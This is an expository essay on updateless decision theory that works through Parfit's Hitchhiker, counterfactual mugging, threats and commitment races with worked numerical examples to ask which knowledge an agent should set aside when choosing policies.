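# Updatelessness about observations, location and mathematics: what an agent should forget when it asks what it would have precommitted to

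## What it means to ask what you would have precommitted to

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. On the usual account, the agent first updates, which means revising its probabilities to reflect everything it has learned. It then picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In updateless decision theory, which took shape largely on the online forum LessWrong, the agent instead asks which plan it would have chosen before it learned certain things, then does what that plan prescribes for its actual situation.

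The approach is appealing because of cases in which someone acts on a prediction of what the agent will do. People in such cases often wish that they had precommitted, that is, bound themselves in advance to an action that looks bad once the time for it comes. A standard introduction is Parfit's Hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Elias Schmied tells roughly as follows in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*. A traveller without money is running out of water in a desert. A driver who predicts people almost perfectly finds her, and he will take her to the city only if he predicts that she will pay him $1,000 on arrival. He has no way to make her pay. He takes her to the city, and once she is safe, paying looks like giving away $1,000 for nothing. But if she were someone who reasoned that way, she would almost certainly still be in the desert.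 Before the ride she would happily have bound herself to pay, so an updateless traveller pays even though she never made that commitment.

Everything hangs on what she is supposed to know in that imagined "before".

### An argument about "current intelligence"

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, worried that agents who care only about consequences have a motive to bind themselves before they have thought things through. He mentioned that he had once resolved to be updateless from then on, and that he was now glad he had been unable to bind himself to it. A commenter asked how updatelessness could have hurt him. As the commenter understood it, an updateless agent doesn't need to make rash commitments early. It can get the benefit of an early commitment by waiting until it faces a predicament and then doing what it would have precommitted to, had it thought about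 that sort of predicament beforehand "but with your current intelligence".

Kokotajlo replied that this hypothetical is hard to spell out. A person's current intelligence includes accumulated wisdom, including the knowledge that situations of this sort happen and how often. If she keeps that knowledge, she is hardly imagining an earlier time. If she removes it, somebody has to explain what "current intelligence" still refers to. "What parts of your mind do we cut out, to construct the hypothetical?" he asked. He had come across several ways of doing it and recalled that none of them worked. Some left in too much wisdom and made the exercise "toothless", because a person who already takes it as given that people will threaten her "commits" to giving in, and bullies carry on as before. Others took out too much and left the person committed to things that are "stupid-in-retrospect".

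The reader replied by comparing a life to a branching tree, with a fork for every observation and every decision that could have gone otherwise. Ideally, an agent would work out the best precommitment for the whole tree in advance. Since that is too much work, the agent waits to see which branch it lands on and only then calculates what the full analysis would have prescribed there. This is a good description of how to save effort, but it does little to answer Kokotajlo. He had asked what belongs in the agent's prior knowledge, and a fork belongs on the tree only if it could have gone otherwise from the point of view of that knowledge.

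### The rule, and the blank in it

A policy π is a plan that assigns an action to every piece of information the agent might receive. The information it has actually received is *i*, and its retained knowledge, K, is what it still takes for granted while it compares policies. Everything outside K counts as forgotten. The updateless rule has two steps.

π* = the policy π with the highest E[U | K, π]

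action = π*(*i*)

In words: find the policy with the highest expected utility, judged on K alone, and then do what that policy prescribes for everything you actually know. An ordinary updating agent puts *i* into the first step and looks directly for the best action given K and *i* together. (Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about how to work out what would follow from a choice: the former count only what the choice brings about, the latter also count what it is evidence for. That is a separate quarrel, and K does not settle it.)

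Suppose, with invented numbers, that survival is worth $1,000,000 to the hitchhiker, and that the driver charges $1,000 and predicts correctly 99 per cent of the time. Let K contain his terms and track record but not the fact that she has reached the city. A policy of paying has an expected value of 0.99 × $999,000, or $989,010, since in the other 1 per cent of cases he misjudges her and drives off. A policy of refusing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,000, so she should pay. If K also contains her safe arrival, paying is worth $999,000 and refusing is worth $1,000,000, so she refuses. Her values and her opinion of the driver are the same in both calculations.

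An agent "forgets" a fact, in this sense, by ignoring it when she weighs policies. She can still use it to carry out the policy she chooses. The traveller still knows that she is in the city, and she needs to know this to follow her policy, "if you reach the city, pay". Similarly, someone can decide on Sunday to carry an umbrella only on wet days without knowing Monday's weather, but on Monday she has to check the weather to follow that policy.

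The umbrella also shows why updatelessness makes no difference most of the time. The expected utility of a policy is a sum over the pieces of information that might arrive:

E[U | K, π] = Σ P(*i* | K, π) · E[U | K, *i*, π]

Suppose that the policy has no influence on which *i* occurs, and that what happens after each *i* depends only on the action the policy assigns to that *i*. Then the agent can maximise the sum one term at a time, which is what an updating agent does when it observes each *i*. The best policy can therefore differ from the updating agent's choices only if one of these conditions fails. The first fails for the hitchhiker, because a policy of refusing to pay makes arrival very unlikely, even though refusing *after* arrival saves $1,000.

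### Three kinds of thing to leave out

K can lack different kinds of knowledge, the most familiar being observations. A homeowner who bought fire insurance in January knows by December that her house did not burn down. If she leaves that observation out when she asks whether the premium was worth paying, she treats a fact about the world as if it were still open, which this literature would call empirical forgetting.

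Indexical forgetting means setting aside knowledge of which person or copy one is, and of where and when one is. For example, a salesman may wake in a hotel room knowing every city and date on his itinerary, but not whether it is Tuesday in Leeds or Thursday in York. He knows all the facts about the tour but not his own position in it, and he could plan the week without knowing his position.

A diner can see every price on her restaurant bill but has not added them up, so she does not yet know whether the total is above $80. She can work it out without observing anything more. If she does the sum and then reasons as if the total were still unknown, that is logical forgetting, which means leaving out conclusions that follow, by calculation or proof, from what one already knew.

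Simply deleting a fact from a list does not work for this last kind. Ordinary probability theory gives probability 1 to whatever follows from things that are certain, so an agent that obeys it perfectly and keeps the prices in K also has the total in K. As Kokotajlo points out in *The Commitment Races problem*, real agents are not logically omniscient, meaning that they do not know every consequence of what they know, so they have to decide how long to think before they commit themselves to anything. Theorists therefore want a model of a mind that is partway through its thinking. One such model is the logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. If it is stopped early, it will be unsure about sums that it would settle later, and its early state can serve as K for an agent that goes on calculating. For logical forgetting,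 choosing K is then more like choosing how long to run the algorithm than choosing which facts to delete.

### Keeping too much, keeping too little

Kokotajlo's two complaints can now be restated as complaints about K. One of them, toothlessness, occurs when K retains so much that the hypothetical precommitment only repeats what the agent would do anyway. For example, if the hitchhiker counts her own arrival among the things she takes for granted, asking what she would have bound herself to do will always give her the updating agent's answer.

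Foolishness is the opposite failure, in which K retains so little that the agent has good reason to regret the policy it chooses. Suppose the same traveller forgets her arrival, as she should, but also forgets the driver's record, so that she rates his predictions no better than a coin toss. Paying is now worth $499,500 and refusing is worth $500,000, so the best policy on that K is to refuse. With these numbers, paying comes out ahead once she rates his accuracy above roughly 50.03 per cent. The driver is in fact 99 per cent accurate, so a traveller who refuses will die in the desert 99 times out of 100. She makes the same bad choice as before, but now because she has forgotten too much rather than too little. Advice to forget more or to forget less is therefore poor unless it specifies which facts to forget.

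Kokotajlo's post has a more everyday example of commitment without enough knowledge. As a toddler, a friend of his would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. He asks readers to imagine how badly this would have gone if she had been physically able to make any commitment she liked and have others believe it. An adult who judged policies using only what that child knew would be in similar trouble.

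People sometimes disagree about whether a policy is foolish. Schmied's essay contains a test case, Bomb*, adapted from one by the philosopher Will MacAskill. You are the last person in the universe and must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box will cover your living room in glitter that takes hours to clean up. You can see a live bomb in the left-hand box, and if you take that box you will burn to death. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there only if he predicted that you would go right on seeing it; otherwise he left the box empty. His predictions fail one time in 10²⁴. If K includes the sight of the bomb, you compare burning to death with hours of cleaning, and go right. If K leaves it out, a policy of going left carries a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death, while a policy of going right almost certainly means hours of cleaning. Unless the death is more than about 10²⁴ times as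 bad as the cleaning, an agent following the updateless rule goes left and burns to death.

MacAskill regards the case as decisive against functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory that also goes left. Schmied reports that another philosopher, Wolfgang Schwarz, calls the recommendation insane. Defenders see going left as an excellent gamble that happened to lose. A bad outcome is not enough to show that the choice was foolish, since worthwhile risks sometimes turn out badly. Critics must also show that something is wrong with the K from which the agent chose. In Bomb*, the two sides disagree about whether K can reasonably leave the bomb's presence an open question when the agent can see the bomb.

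### "Good to have been precommitted to"

Schmied is sympathetic to going left, and in his essay he tries to make such choices seem less outlandish. He suggests that people stop arguing about whether it is *rational* to pay the driver or take the bomb, and instead make one "generalized precommitment" now to always do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. He calls this the great commitment and describes it as tautologically beneficial. He quotes a similar summary of updatelessness from Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, in which an agent does "whatever your earlier self would have committed to do".

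The tautology is easy to state because it leaves out the hard part. Schmied grants that it is not yet clear what "good to have been precommitted to" means, and adds, half joking, that "we can figure out the details later". He assigns those details to a field he names commitment theory, the study of which situations the great commitment covers. That is a fair division of labour, but it leaves open what information we should use to judge whether a precommitment is good. Someone who has made the great commitment and finds herself at the cash machine, or in front of the bomb, still has to decide what to leave in K, and the commitment doesn't help her do so.

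One commenter under *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* proposed specifying K by imagining that you made the precommitment at any time before the first experience that told you you would face this problem. This works for the hitchhiker, but defining K by a date is crude. A woman who grew up among bullies learned that threats are common many years before today's threat, so her K will contain that knowledge and may well be ineffective. Choosing an earlier date removes everything she has learned since, useful or not, which is the loss that "with your current intelligence" was supposed to prevent. A date also doesn't help with the restaurant bill, whose total was already fixed when the diner first read the prices.

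Another commenter argued in the opposite direction: if people forgot a very large part of what they have observed, they might lose their reasons for thinking that their own values are common elsewhere in the universe, and might then give more weight to the values of others. Schmied answered that this is "selectively updateless", because it forgets that our civilisation exists but keeps that civilisation's discovery that the universe is very large. He thought the combination made no sense. He may be right about that K, but his objection applies to every usable K, since all of them are selective, including the hitchhiker's, which leaves out the ride but keeps the driver's reputation.

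There may be no neutral way to choose K. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) argues that no rule independent of an agent's beliefs can determine when it should let its choices depend on a piece of information. Agents with different starting beliefs will decide this differently, and each has to decide before finding out whether the dependence would have helped. If so, the choice of K has to be argued case by case, by asking what the agent forgets, what it keeps, whether its choice changes as a result, and who is better off for the change.

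The answers are easy to accept at the cash machine. The traveller forgets that she has arrived but remembers the driver's terms and his skill at prediction, so she pays where she would otherwise have walked off. She gains from this, because the driver leaves behind travellers who would not pay. In the room with the bomb, the person who goes left gains nothing. If anybody gains, it is a version of that person who found the box empty, and Schmied concedes that we have no reason to think such versions exist.

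## Paying after a lost coin toss: forgetting an observation

The hitchhiker who pays her driver is alive because she is the kind of person who pays. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case in which the person asked to pay has gained nothing from being that kind of person. Omega, a being that never lies and can work out what you would do in situations that never arise, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided that you are someone who would hand over $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega now asks for the $100.

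Nesov rules out the easy reasons to pay. You first heard of the game after the toss, so you had no chance to sign a contract that would fine you for refusing. You will never meet Omega again. He also stipulates that the coin lands tails in practically all parallel universes, so you can't console yourself with the thought that another you collects the prize in one of them.

Let K, the retained knowledge, contain Omega's rules and the fairness of the coin but not the result. A policy of refusing is worth nothing. A policy of paying is worth

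½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950,

so an updateless agent hands over the money. The coin doesn't have to be fair. If *p* is the probability that K gives to heads, paying is better whenever

*p* × $10,000 > (1 − *p*) × $100,

which means whenever *p* is above 1/101, or just under 1 per cent. For a price C and a prize W, the threshold is C/(C + W).

Because of the threshold, an updateless agent refuses some bad offers. A comment under *Two Types of Updatelessness*, a short post on when forgetting helps, describes an Omega that asks you for $10 in the real world in exchange for $1 million in a world you always thought incredibly unlikely. Omega thought that world likely, but the formula uses your own probability, *p*, so you keep your $10 if you gave that world less than a 1 in 100,001 chance.

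Once K includes the result again, the probability of heads drops to zero, paying is worth −$100, and refusing is worth nothing. Comparing whole policies instead of single acts doesn't help, since "pay if asked" is also worth −$100 to an agent who takes it as given that she has been asked. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) makes the same point in general terms: selecting a policy while conditioning on your observations does not have the desired effect. This is the simplest case of toothlessness. A follow-up post, *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009), asks where the 0.5 in Nesov's sum comes from. This is a good question because no updating agent still assigns that probability once Omega has finished speaking.

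### Would you have bound yourself?

Most arguments for paying start from what you would choose before learning the result of the toss. Suppose that someone offers today to turn you into a person who will pay Omega tomorrow, and you don't know how the coin will land. As another comment on *Two Types of Updatelessness* points out, you should accept under ordinary expected utility theory. So if you follow a theory under which you should refuse to pay tomorrow, you have a reason to replace that theory today. A reflectively consistent agent has no reason to replace its own way of deciding. The commenter thinks studying theories without this property is a waste of time, since an AI that used one would soon abandon it.

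That is a good reason to accept the offer, but Nesov's victim never received one. In 2004 the philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued that the ability to bind yourself is useful, but that a theory is not to blame if its followers do worse because they lack it. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Christopher Meacham, 2010) retells one of their cases, in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one. The whole apple is worth 1 unit to her, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up 9 units worse off than if she had refused them all.

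Meacham thinks this changes the subject. An agent who can bind herself has an extra option, so she faces a different decision, and showing that a theory's followers would do well in another situation does not defend the theory. He adds that some rules keep Eve in the garden without any binding, so the failure is avoidable. His reply seems right about Eve, but it is weaker against someone who refuses to pay Omega, because Eve leaves the garden worse off by her own reckoning, while the refuser ends up $100 richer than if she had paid.

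A card game in *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a more ordinary example of the gain from paying. Alice draws a card, which is high or low with equal probability, and may show it to Bob, who knows how she thinks. Bob then estimates the chance that the card is high. Alice loses nothing if he is sure it is low, 25 cents if he thinks high and low are equally likely, and $1 if he is sure it is high. When she holds a low card, she is tempted to show it because she would then lose nothing. But if she shows every low card, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 half the time, or 50 cents on average. If she hides every card, she loses only 25 cents. *Embedded Agency* treats the game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging, with the low card in the place of tails. Bob plays Omega's part, which requires a good idea of Alice's habits but no supernatural powers.

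Alice probably plays more than one hand, though, and people's intuitions about paying often seem to rely on similar repetition. According to the LessWrong entry on the case, Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that most people say yes if Omega is a regular part of the environment that keeps making such offers. In that world a payer collects $10,000 at about half of her meetings with Omega. Nesov ruled this out by saying that you would never see Omega again.

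The same thing happens with a more everyday version from the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging*. A prize company comes to your house with the last two tickets in a $10,000 lottery, one of which must win. You are out, so a friend buys one for you with $100 of his own money. It loses, and he would like his money back. Some readers agreed that you owe it to him, because the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Others pointed out that you also have a friendship to look after, and that nothing in the story makes him give you a winning ticket only if you would have paid for a losing one. Without the friend and his future favours, the feeling of debt is much weaker.

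### Gains for a self you no longer believe in

The strongest objection to paying is that the agent who pays is not the one who could benefit. *Two Types of Updatelessness* calls a case all-upside if forgetting benefits the agent who is deciding, and mixed-upside if the benefit goes to "other possible selves". Counterfactual mugging is mixed-upside, because only a version of you who saw heads could profit from your paying, and you know that version doesn't exist. The post adds that the claim of higher expected value is "quite subjective" here, because it depends entirely on the prior.

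One reply was that the gains go to different possible selves in both kinds of case. On this view, the real difference is that in counterfactual mugging you will still be in the same situation whatever you choose, whereas in the all-upside cases a different choice could mean that your situation never came about. The response was to accept this and restate the contrast. All-upside choices rule out possible worlds in a way that is definitely an improvement, while mixed-upside choices gamble on which worlds to improve. Someone who has already seen the gamble fail can reasonably ask why she should still stick to it.

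It can make sense to pay for the sake of the self you would have been had the coin landed the other way. In a variant of the game, Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid on the other side. An agent who always pays ends up with $9,900 whichever side comes up, while one who always refuses gets nothing. But once you've seen the coin, paying doesn't affect your reward, which depends only on what you would have done on the other side. A strict updater therefore refuses on both sides and is certain to miss out on $9,900.

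The symmetrical game shows that being indifferent to the other side of the coin can lose money even for the person who is indifferent. But it persuades because caring about the other side leaves her better off however the coin lands. In Nesov's version, refusing on tails leaves her $100 better off, and nothing later offsets that. If she doesn't care how things would have gone for her on heads, the expected gain of $4,950 gives her no reason to start, because it gives heads half the weight and she now gives it none. Before the toss she would have wanted to be someone who pays. But she made no promise, and showing that she is mistaken to refuse now takes a further argument beyond the appeal to what she would have bound herself to do.

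### Before the toss, or before Omega?

Suppose that she is persuaded anyway, and agrees to forget the result. She still has to decide what else to forget. Meacham has a general answer, which he calls cohesive decision theory. An agent should do whatever she would have bound herself to do if she had been able, and he measures this by her initial credences, meaning her starting probabilities. The value of a policy π is

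CoEU(π) = Σ *ic*(*w* : π) · *iu*(*w*),

where the sum runs over possible worlds *w*, *iu*(*w*) is how much she initially valued each one, and *ic*(*w* : π) is how likely she initially thought it, on the supposition that she follows π. (The colon is a placeholder that lets causal and evidential theorists each read "on the supposition" in their own way.) This is the updateless rule with K set to the agent's starting point, and she still uses what she has learned since then to carry the policy out.

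Meacham reports that several people asked him why anyone should act on what seemed reasonable at the start rather than what seems reasonable now. He replies that if "reasonable" means having the highest expected utility given one's current beliefs, the question assumes the standard theory he is challenging. He thinks we should judge the rule by whether its advice is intuitively correct. That is a fair test, but people have conflicting intuitions about the rule's advice in counterfactual mugging.

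He has more difficulty saying which credences are the initial ones. He finds it arbitrary to choose the first that the agent ever had, since one might as well pick the last. He prefers what he calls ur-priors, the credences that she ought to have if she had no evidence. A third possibility, which he credits to Dennis Whitcomb, is the starting credences of an ideal person in her situation. For someone with no evidence, Omega is only one of the countless beings that might exist, and a policy of paying has to be worthwhile when all of them are taken into account.

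A commenter under Nesov's post proposed a rival to Omega called No-mega, which is just as trustworthy but asks you for nothing and offers you no choice. No-mega predicts what you would have done if you had met Omega instead and lost the toss, and gives you $10,000 if you would have refused to pay and nothing otherwise. The commenter then imagined a box from which No-mega emerges with a known probability *q*, and Omega otherwise. What should you commit to before you open it?

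Paying is worth (1 − *q*) × $4,950 and refusing is worth *q* × $10,000. Paying is therefore the better policy only if *q* is below 99/299, or about 33 per cent. If the two beings are equally likely, refusing is worth $5,000 and paying $2,475. The inventor of No-mega concluded that the best precommitment depends on which being you expect to meet. He expected to meet neither, so he was not going to precommit either way.

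Others thought this missed the point, because in Nesov's story Omega has turned up and No-mega hasn't. Someone replied, "But you aren't supposed to be updating". If K leaves out everything since before the box opened, an agent may refuse Omega because of a being she can see is not there. If K leaves out nothing, she refuses because she has seen tails. K gives Nesov's verdict only if it includes Omega's arrival but leaves out the result of the coin toss, and it is hard to say what justifies leaving out only that. The world where the coin landed heads and the world where No-mega came out of the box are alike in that the agent's policy would earn money in each and she knows she is in neither.

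Two replies in a later discussion, *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* (UDT is short for updateless decision theory), try to get round this. The first concedes that the answer depends on the prior, but says that with a broad enough prior you pay, because beings like Omega are more likely to exist than their opposites. If so, the case for paying depends on a guess about which strange beings are more common, which is a much weaker basis than the coin. The second holds that a thought experiment tests one feature of a theory, and that if we find ourselves weighing up rival beings, we should change the experiment. That is reasonable if we want to know what updatelessness is, but less helpful to an agent who has to live by it and can't choose which experiments to be in.

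The debate over *In defense of open minded UDT* shows how widely an agent could act foolishly by ignoring what it has observed. The post imagines "lizard worlds", in which lizards reward agents for updating on their observations. An ordinary agent sees no lizards and stops considering them. An agent that judges every policy from a broad early prior can't do this, because K never includes its evidence against lizards. One reader objected that for every world that rewards a behaviour there could be another that penalises it, so the effects might cancel. The response admitted to some overstatement but doubted that everything would cancel, and expected "many situations" in which such an agent's actions depend more on alternative possibilities than on what it knows about its own world. A very early prior may also fail to cover the situation that eventually arises. *Embedded Agency* concedes that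 updateless decision theory only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation.

### A hint about the coin

So the agent wants to forget the result of the toss without forgetting everything that might be evidence about it. A smaller game shows when she can safely keep such evidence. Omega now offers a prize of $2 and asks for $1 when she loses, so by the earlier formula she should pay if the winning side has a probability above 1/3. Before the toss she may look at a hint, which is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable and matches the coin 75 per cent of the time.

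If she ignores the hint and always pays, she can expect ½ × $2 − ½ × $1, or $0.50. If she pays only after a favourable hint, she receives $2 in the 3/8 of cases where the hint is favourable and she wins the toss, and pays $1 in the 1/8 of cases where the hint is favourable and she loses. No money changes hands after an unfavourable hint, so she can expect 3/8 × $2 − 1/8 × $1, or $0.625. The hint helps because an unfavourable one lowers the chance of winning to 1/4, which is below the threshold.

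She can leave the hint out of K and still reach the same policy, as long as K contains the hint's accuracy. But she forgets too much if she goes back to a prior so early that the hint is worthless under it. She will then always pay, and lose an eighth of a dollar a game.

Behind the example is a well-known theorem, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967: free evidence cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility. The version needed here replaces actions with policies for the toss. Write *h* for the hint and π for what she would do on each side of the coin. Then

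Σ P(*h*) · max_π E[U | *h*, π] ≥ max_π Σ P(*h*) · E[U | *h*, π].

On the left she looks at the hint and then picks the best π for it. On the right she must settle on a single π for all hints. The left side can't be smaller, since after each hint she is free to pick the policy that she would have settled on anyway. (The proof uses ordinary probabilities, so it doesn't carry over directly to the same bet on a digit of pi.)

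*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists independence between acts and states among the theorem's conditions, and notes that the guarantee fails in games without it. In the game with Omega, the relevant condition is that what she earns after one hint must not depend on what she would have done after another. The sums above rely on this condition without stating it. When the coin wins, Omega has to imagine it losing, and the sums are correct only if Omega imagines her looking at the same hint.

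Omega might instead imagine the whole episode again, with a losing coin and a fresh hint, which would be unfavourable three times out of four. The expected winnings would then be quite different.

| Policy | Omega keeps the hint fixed | Omega redraws the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Pay only after a favourable hint | $0.625 | $0.125 |
| Pay only after an unfavourable hint | −$0.125 | $0.375 |
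| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

In the right-hand column, an agent who looks at the hint and adds it to K pays after a favourable hint. After an unfavourable one, she gives the coin a 1/4 chance of winning and refuses. This puts her on the second row, with $0.125, when she could have had $0.50 by choosing a policy before she looked. Refusing after unfavourable hints loses her the reward in most games where the real hint was favourable, because Omega usually imagines an unfavourable one. If Omega *always* imagines an unfavourable hint beside the losing coin, paying only after favourable hints costs her $0.125 a game on average, because she sometimes pays but is never rewarded.

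An agent can therefore safely include evidence in K if it stays the same in the alternative the predictor imagines. An agent who wants the winnings she could have expected beforehand thus has a principled reason to forget the toss. Omega rewards her on heads for what she would do on tails, so it doesn't keep the result fixed. Omega does keep their meeting fixed, because it would have dealt with her whichever way the coin landed. If No-mega were not a possibility, she could include the meeting in K and still pay. But No-mega rewards people who have never met Omega for what they would do if they had, so it doesn't keep the meeting fixed. An agent who takes No-mega seriously has to leave the meeting out of K as well, and must then estimate *q* without using what she saw come out of the box.

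## Resisting a threat: forgetting that threats are common

Like Omega, people who make threats can act on what they expect their target to do. Simple arithmetic shows when Kokotajlo is right that remembering how common threats are makes a precommitment ineffective.

Suppose you lose 10 if you give in to a threat, and 100 if you resist and the threatener carries it out. A share *q* of threateners are stubborn and threaten everyone. The rest predict how people will respond and threaten only those they expect to yield. You will meet one threatener, and you have to choose a policy without knowing which kind he is.

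If your policy is to yield, either kind will threaten you, and you lose 10. If your policy is to resist, only a stubborn one will threaten you, so you lose 100*q* on average. Resisting is better whenever

100*q* < 10,

which means whenever *q* is below 0.1. If 5 per cent of threateners are stubborn, resisting costs 5 on average, half as much as yielding, although 1 resister in 20 loses the full 100. The threshold is slightly lower if the predictors make mistakes. If they misjudge 1 person in 100, resisting is better only when *q* is below about 0.09.

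*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) discusses a blackmailer who predicts perfectly and never threatens anyone who would refuse to pay, so *q* is zero. Once he has released his computer virus, a causal decision theorist regrets it but thinks she can now decide only whether to pay, so she pays. Yet if she knew in advance that someone was about to learn how she makes decisions, she would spend money to bind herself to refuse.

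### A rate that depends on the victim

If K contains the threat she has just received, she compares losing 100 by resisting with losing 10 by yielding, and she yields whatever *q* is. The hitchhiker makes the same mistake when she takes her arrival for granted. Kokotajlo's victim remembers only that threats are likely. Let *r* be the chance that someone threatens her. If she treats *r* as the same under every policy, she expects to lose 100*r* by resisting and 10*r* by yielding, so she still yields.

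She assumes that her policy doesn't affect how likely a threat is, so *r* appears on both sides and cancels out. She would therefore also yield if she thought threats were extremely rare, and forgetting that they are common doesn't help her.

She can remember the rate without making this assumption. Suppose that the predictors are perfect, that 5 per cent of threateners are stubborn, and that 90 per cent of the people around her yield. Everyone who yields receives a threat, as do 5 per cent of those who resist, so the rate she remembers is 90.5 per cent. But if she resists, her own chance of receiving a threat is 5 per cent, and she still expects to lose half as much by resisting as by yielding. So besides the overall rate, she needs to know how often people who resist receive threats.

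That may be hard to find out, because few people around her resist, and those who do may receive fewer threats for other reasons, such as being rich or strong. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) gives a formula for choosing in such cases. The agent supposes that her decision procedure produced a different answer, then recalculates everything that depends on that answer, including other people's predictions. But to use the formula she needs a map of what depends on what, and the paper describes working out such a map from observation as perhaps the largest open problem in its field.

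The test from the coin toss explains why she can remember how the world generally goes but has to forget this particular threat. The share of stubborn threateners would have been the same under any policy of hers, whereas the threat might never have come. But a threat is also evidence about *q*, because if she resists and the predictors are reliable, anyone who threatens her must be stubborn. If she then raises her estimate of *q* from 0.05 to 0.2, she will yield, and a predictor who foresees this has a reason to threaten her. She is safer estimating *q* from what happens to other people, which doesn't depend on her policy.

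### Committing before anyone else does

Making a good estimate takes time, and *The Commitment Races problem* argues that waiting can be harmful. In the game of Chicken, two drivers drive straight at each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because the other driver can now only swerve or crash. Kokotajlo describes agents who look only at future consequences as both bullies and cowards. They make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves, no matter how the threat came about. When two such agents meet, the one who commits first can take nearly everything.

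An agent can commit "first" without committing earlier by the clock. In Kokotajlo's account, each agent learns about the others at its own pace and gives way to the commitments it knows about when it chooses. An agent that thinks longer discovers more commitments to give way to, so agents have a reason to fix their policies while they still know very little. He adds that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once.

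Kokotajlo considers the objection that no intelligent agent would make a commitment with obviously terrible results. He answers that the race to commit gives agents a reason to stop thinking before the results become obvious. He also considers the objection that people today rarely carry out very harmful threats. He replies that people are restrained by concern for their reputations and find it hard to bind themselves for life, while an AI could bind itself by altering its own code.

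In his example of how this could end, two AI systems think about game theory for a little while, then rebuild themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily. Their definitions of bullying differ slightly. One thinks it means demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war.

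Both solutions are rules for sharing the gains from an agreement. In the notation of *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), *u*₁ and *u*₂ are what the two parties get from a possible agreement, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are what they get if they fail to agree. Nash's rule picks the agreement with the largest product

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂).

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule works out the most each party could gain from any possible agreement, then divides the actual gains in the same proportion.

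Suppose Ann and Ben can share $100 if they agree and get nothing if they don't. Each of them values every dollar equally, except that Ben has no use for more than $50. Nash's rule gives them $50 each, because that split maximizes the product of their gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule divides the money in proportion to the most each could gain, which is $100 for Ann and $50 for Ben, so she gets $66.67 and he gets $33.33.

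Two careful thinkers could easily prefer different rules. Nash's rule is attractive because removing agreements nobody would have chosen never changes the result, so it doesn't matter that Ben can't use $80. But under the same rule, oddly, one party can lose because new agreements become possible. *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) gives an example in which the payoffs go from 0.7 each to 0.8 and 0.65. Kalai and Smorodinsky designed their rule to prevent this.

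If Ann insists on the Kalai-Smorodinsky share and Ben on the Nash share, they demand $116.67 between them and end up fighting. If Ann had chosen Nash's rule and Ben the other, they would have demanded only $83.33 and had no reason to fight. The danger arises when each side adopts the rule that pays it more. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) identifies disagreement over such rules as an important obstacle in lopsided bargaining problems, and reports that agents do better if they can follow different norms in different circumstances. That helps agents who are still willing to adapt, but Ann and Ben made their commitments so that they would not adapt to each other.

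An escape clause has a similar weakness. In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between powerful AIs, published a research agenda that describes two AIs, each of which commits to demanding 60 per cent of something before it can check what the other has done. Each could promise to withdraw its demand if the two clash. But each might expect the other to exploit that promise by demanding more, and so not make it.

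### Thinking of something new

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) gives the main reply to the worry about foolish commitments. It starts by distinguishing two kinds of ignorance. An agent may be unsure which of several possibilities is true, or she may never have thought of one of them, like someone who finds out halfway through a board game that it has another rule. The paper calls the discovery of a new possibility "awareness growth". Ordinary learning moves probability between possibilities the agent already has in mind. It can't revise the probability of something she has never considered, because she never gave it one.

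In their version of Chicken, Alice sees a predictor's move before she makes hers. A normal predictor knows exactly how she would respond. He swerves if she would dare whatever he does, and dares if she would respond by swerving. A "crazy" predictor always dares. He need not be irrational, since he may have committed himself because of an idea of fairness that Alice has never come across. She loses 1 if he dares and she swerves, and 10 if they both dare. If *p* is her prior probability that he is crazy, she loses 10*p* on average by always daring, and 1 by swerving whenever he dares. She should therefore always dare if *p* is below 0.1. This is the same threshold as in the threat case, because disaster is again ten times as bad as giving way.

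Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans to dare and expects every predictor to swerve. The predictor she faces dares, and it occurs to her that he may be crazy. A closed-minded agent would ignore this thought and keep to her plan. An open-minded agent chooses the prior she should have had at the start, in light of everything she can now conceive of. She then follows the policy that is best under that prior among those consistent with what she has already done.

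When Alice sees the predictor dare, she adds a new possibility to K, but not the fact that he dared. If she decides that she should have given crazy predictors a probability of 5 per cent, she still dares, and she will crash if this one is crazy. If she treats the two kinds of predictor as equally likely, she swerves. Macé and colleagues use this second assumption as an unrealistic illustration.

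Others can exploit Alice's willingness to revise. If a normal predictor foresees that she will swerve once she has thought of crazy predictors, he will dare so that she thinks of them. She then loses 1 to him, although he would have swerved against a closed-minded Alice. Macé and colleagues therefore compare two versions of open-mindedness. The ex ante optimal version always follows the best policy on the revised prior, even when this leads to such a loss. The unexploitable version keeps the old policy whenever changing it would let someone exploit the agent in this way. They show that an agent can't always be both ex ante optimal and unexploitable.

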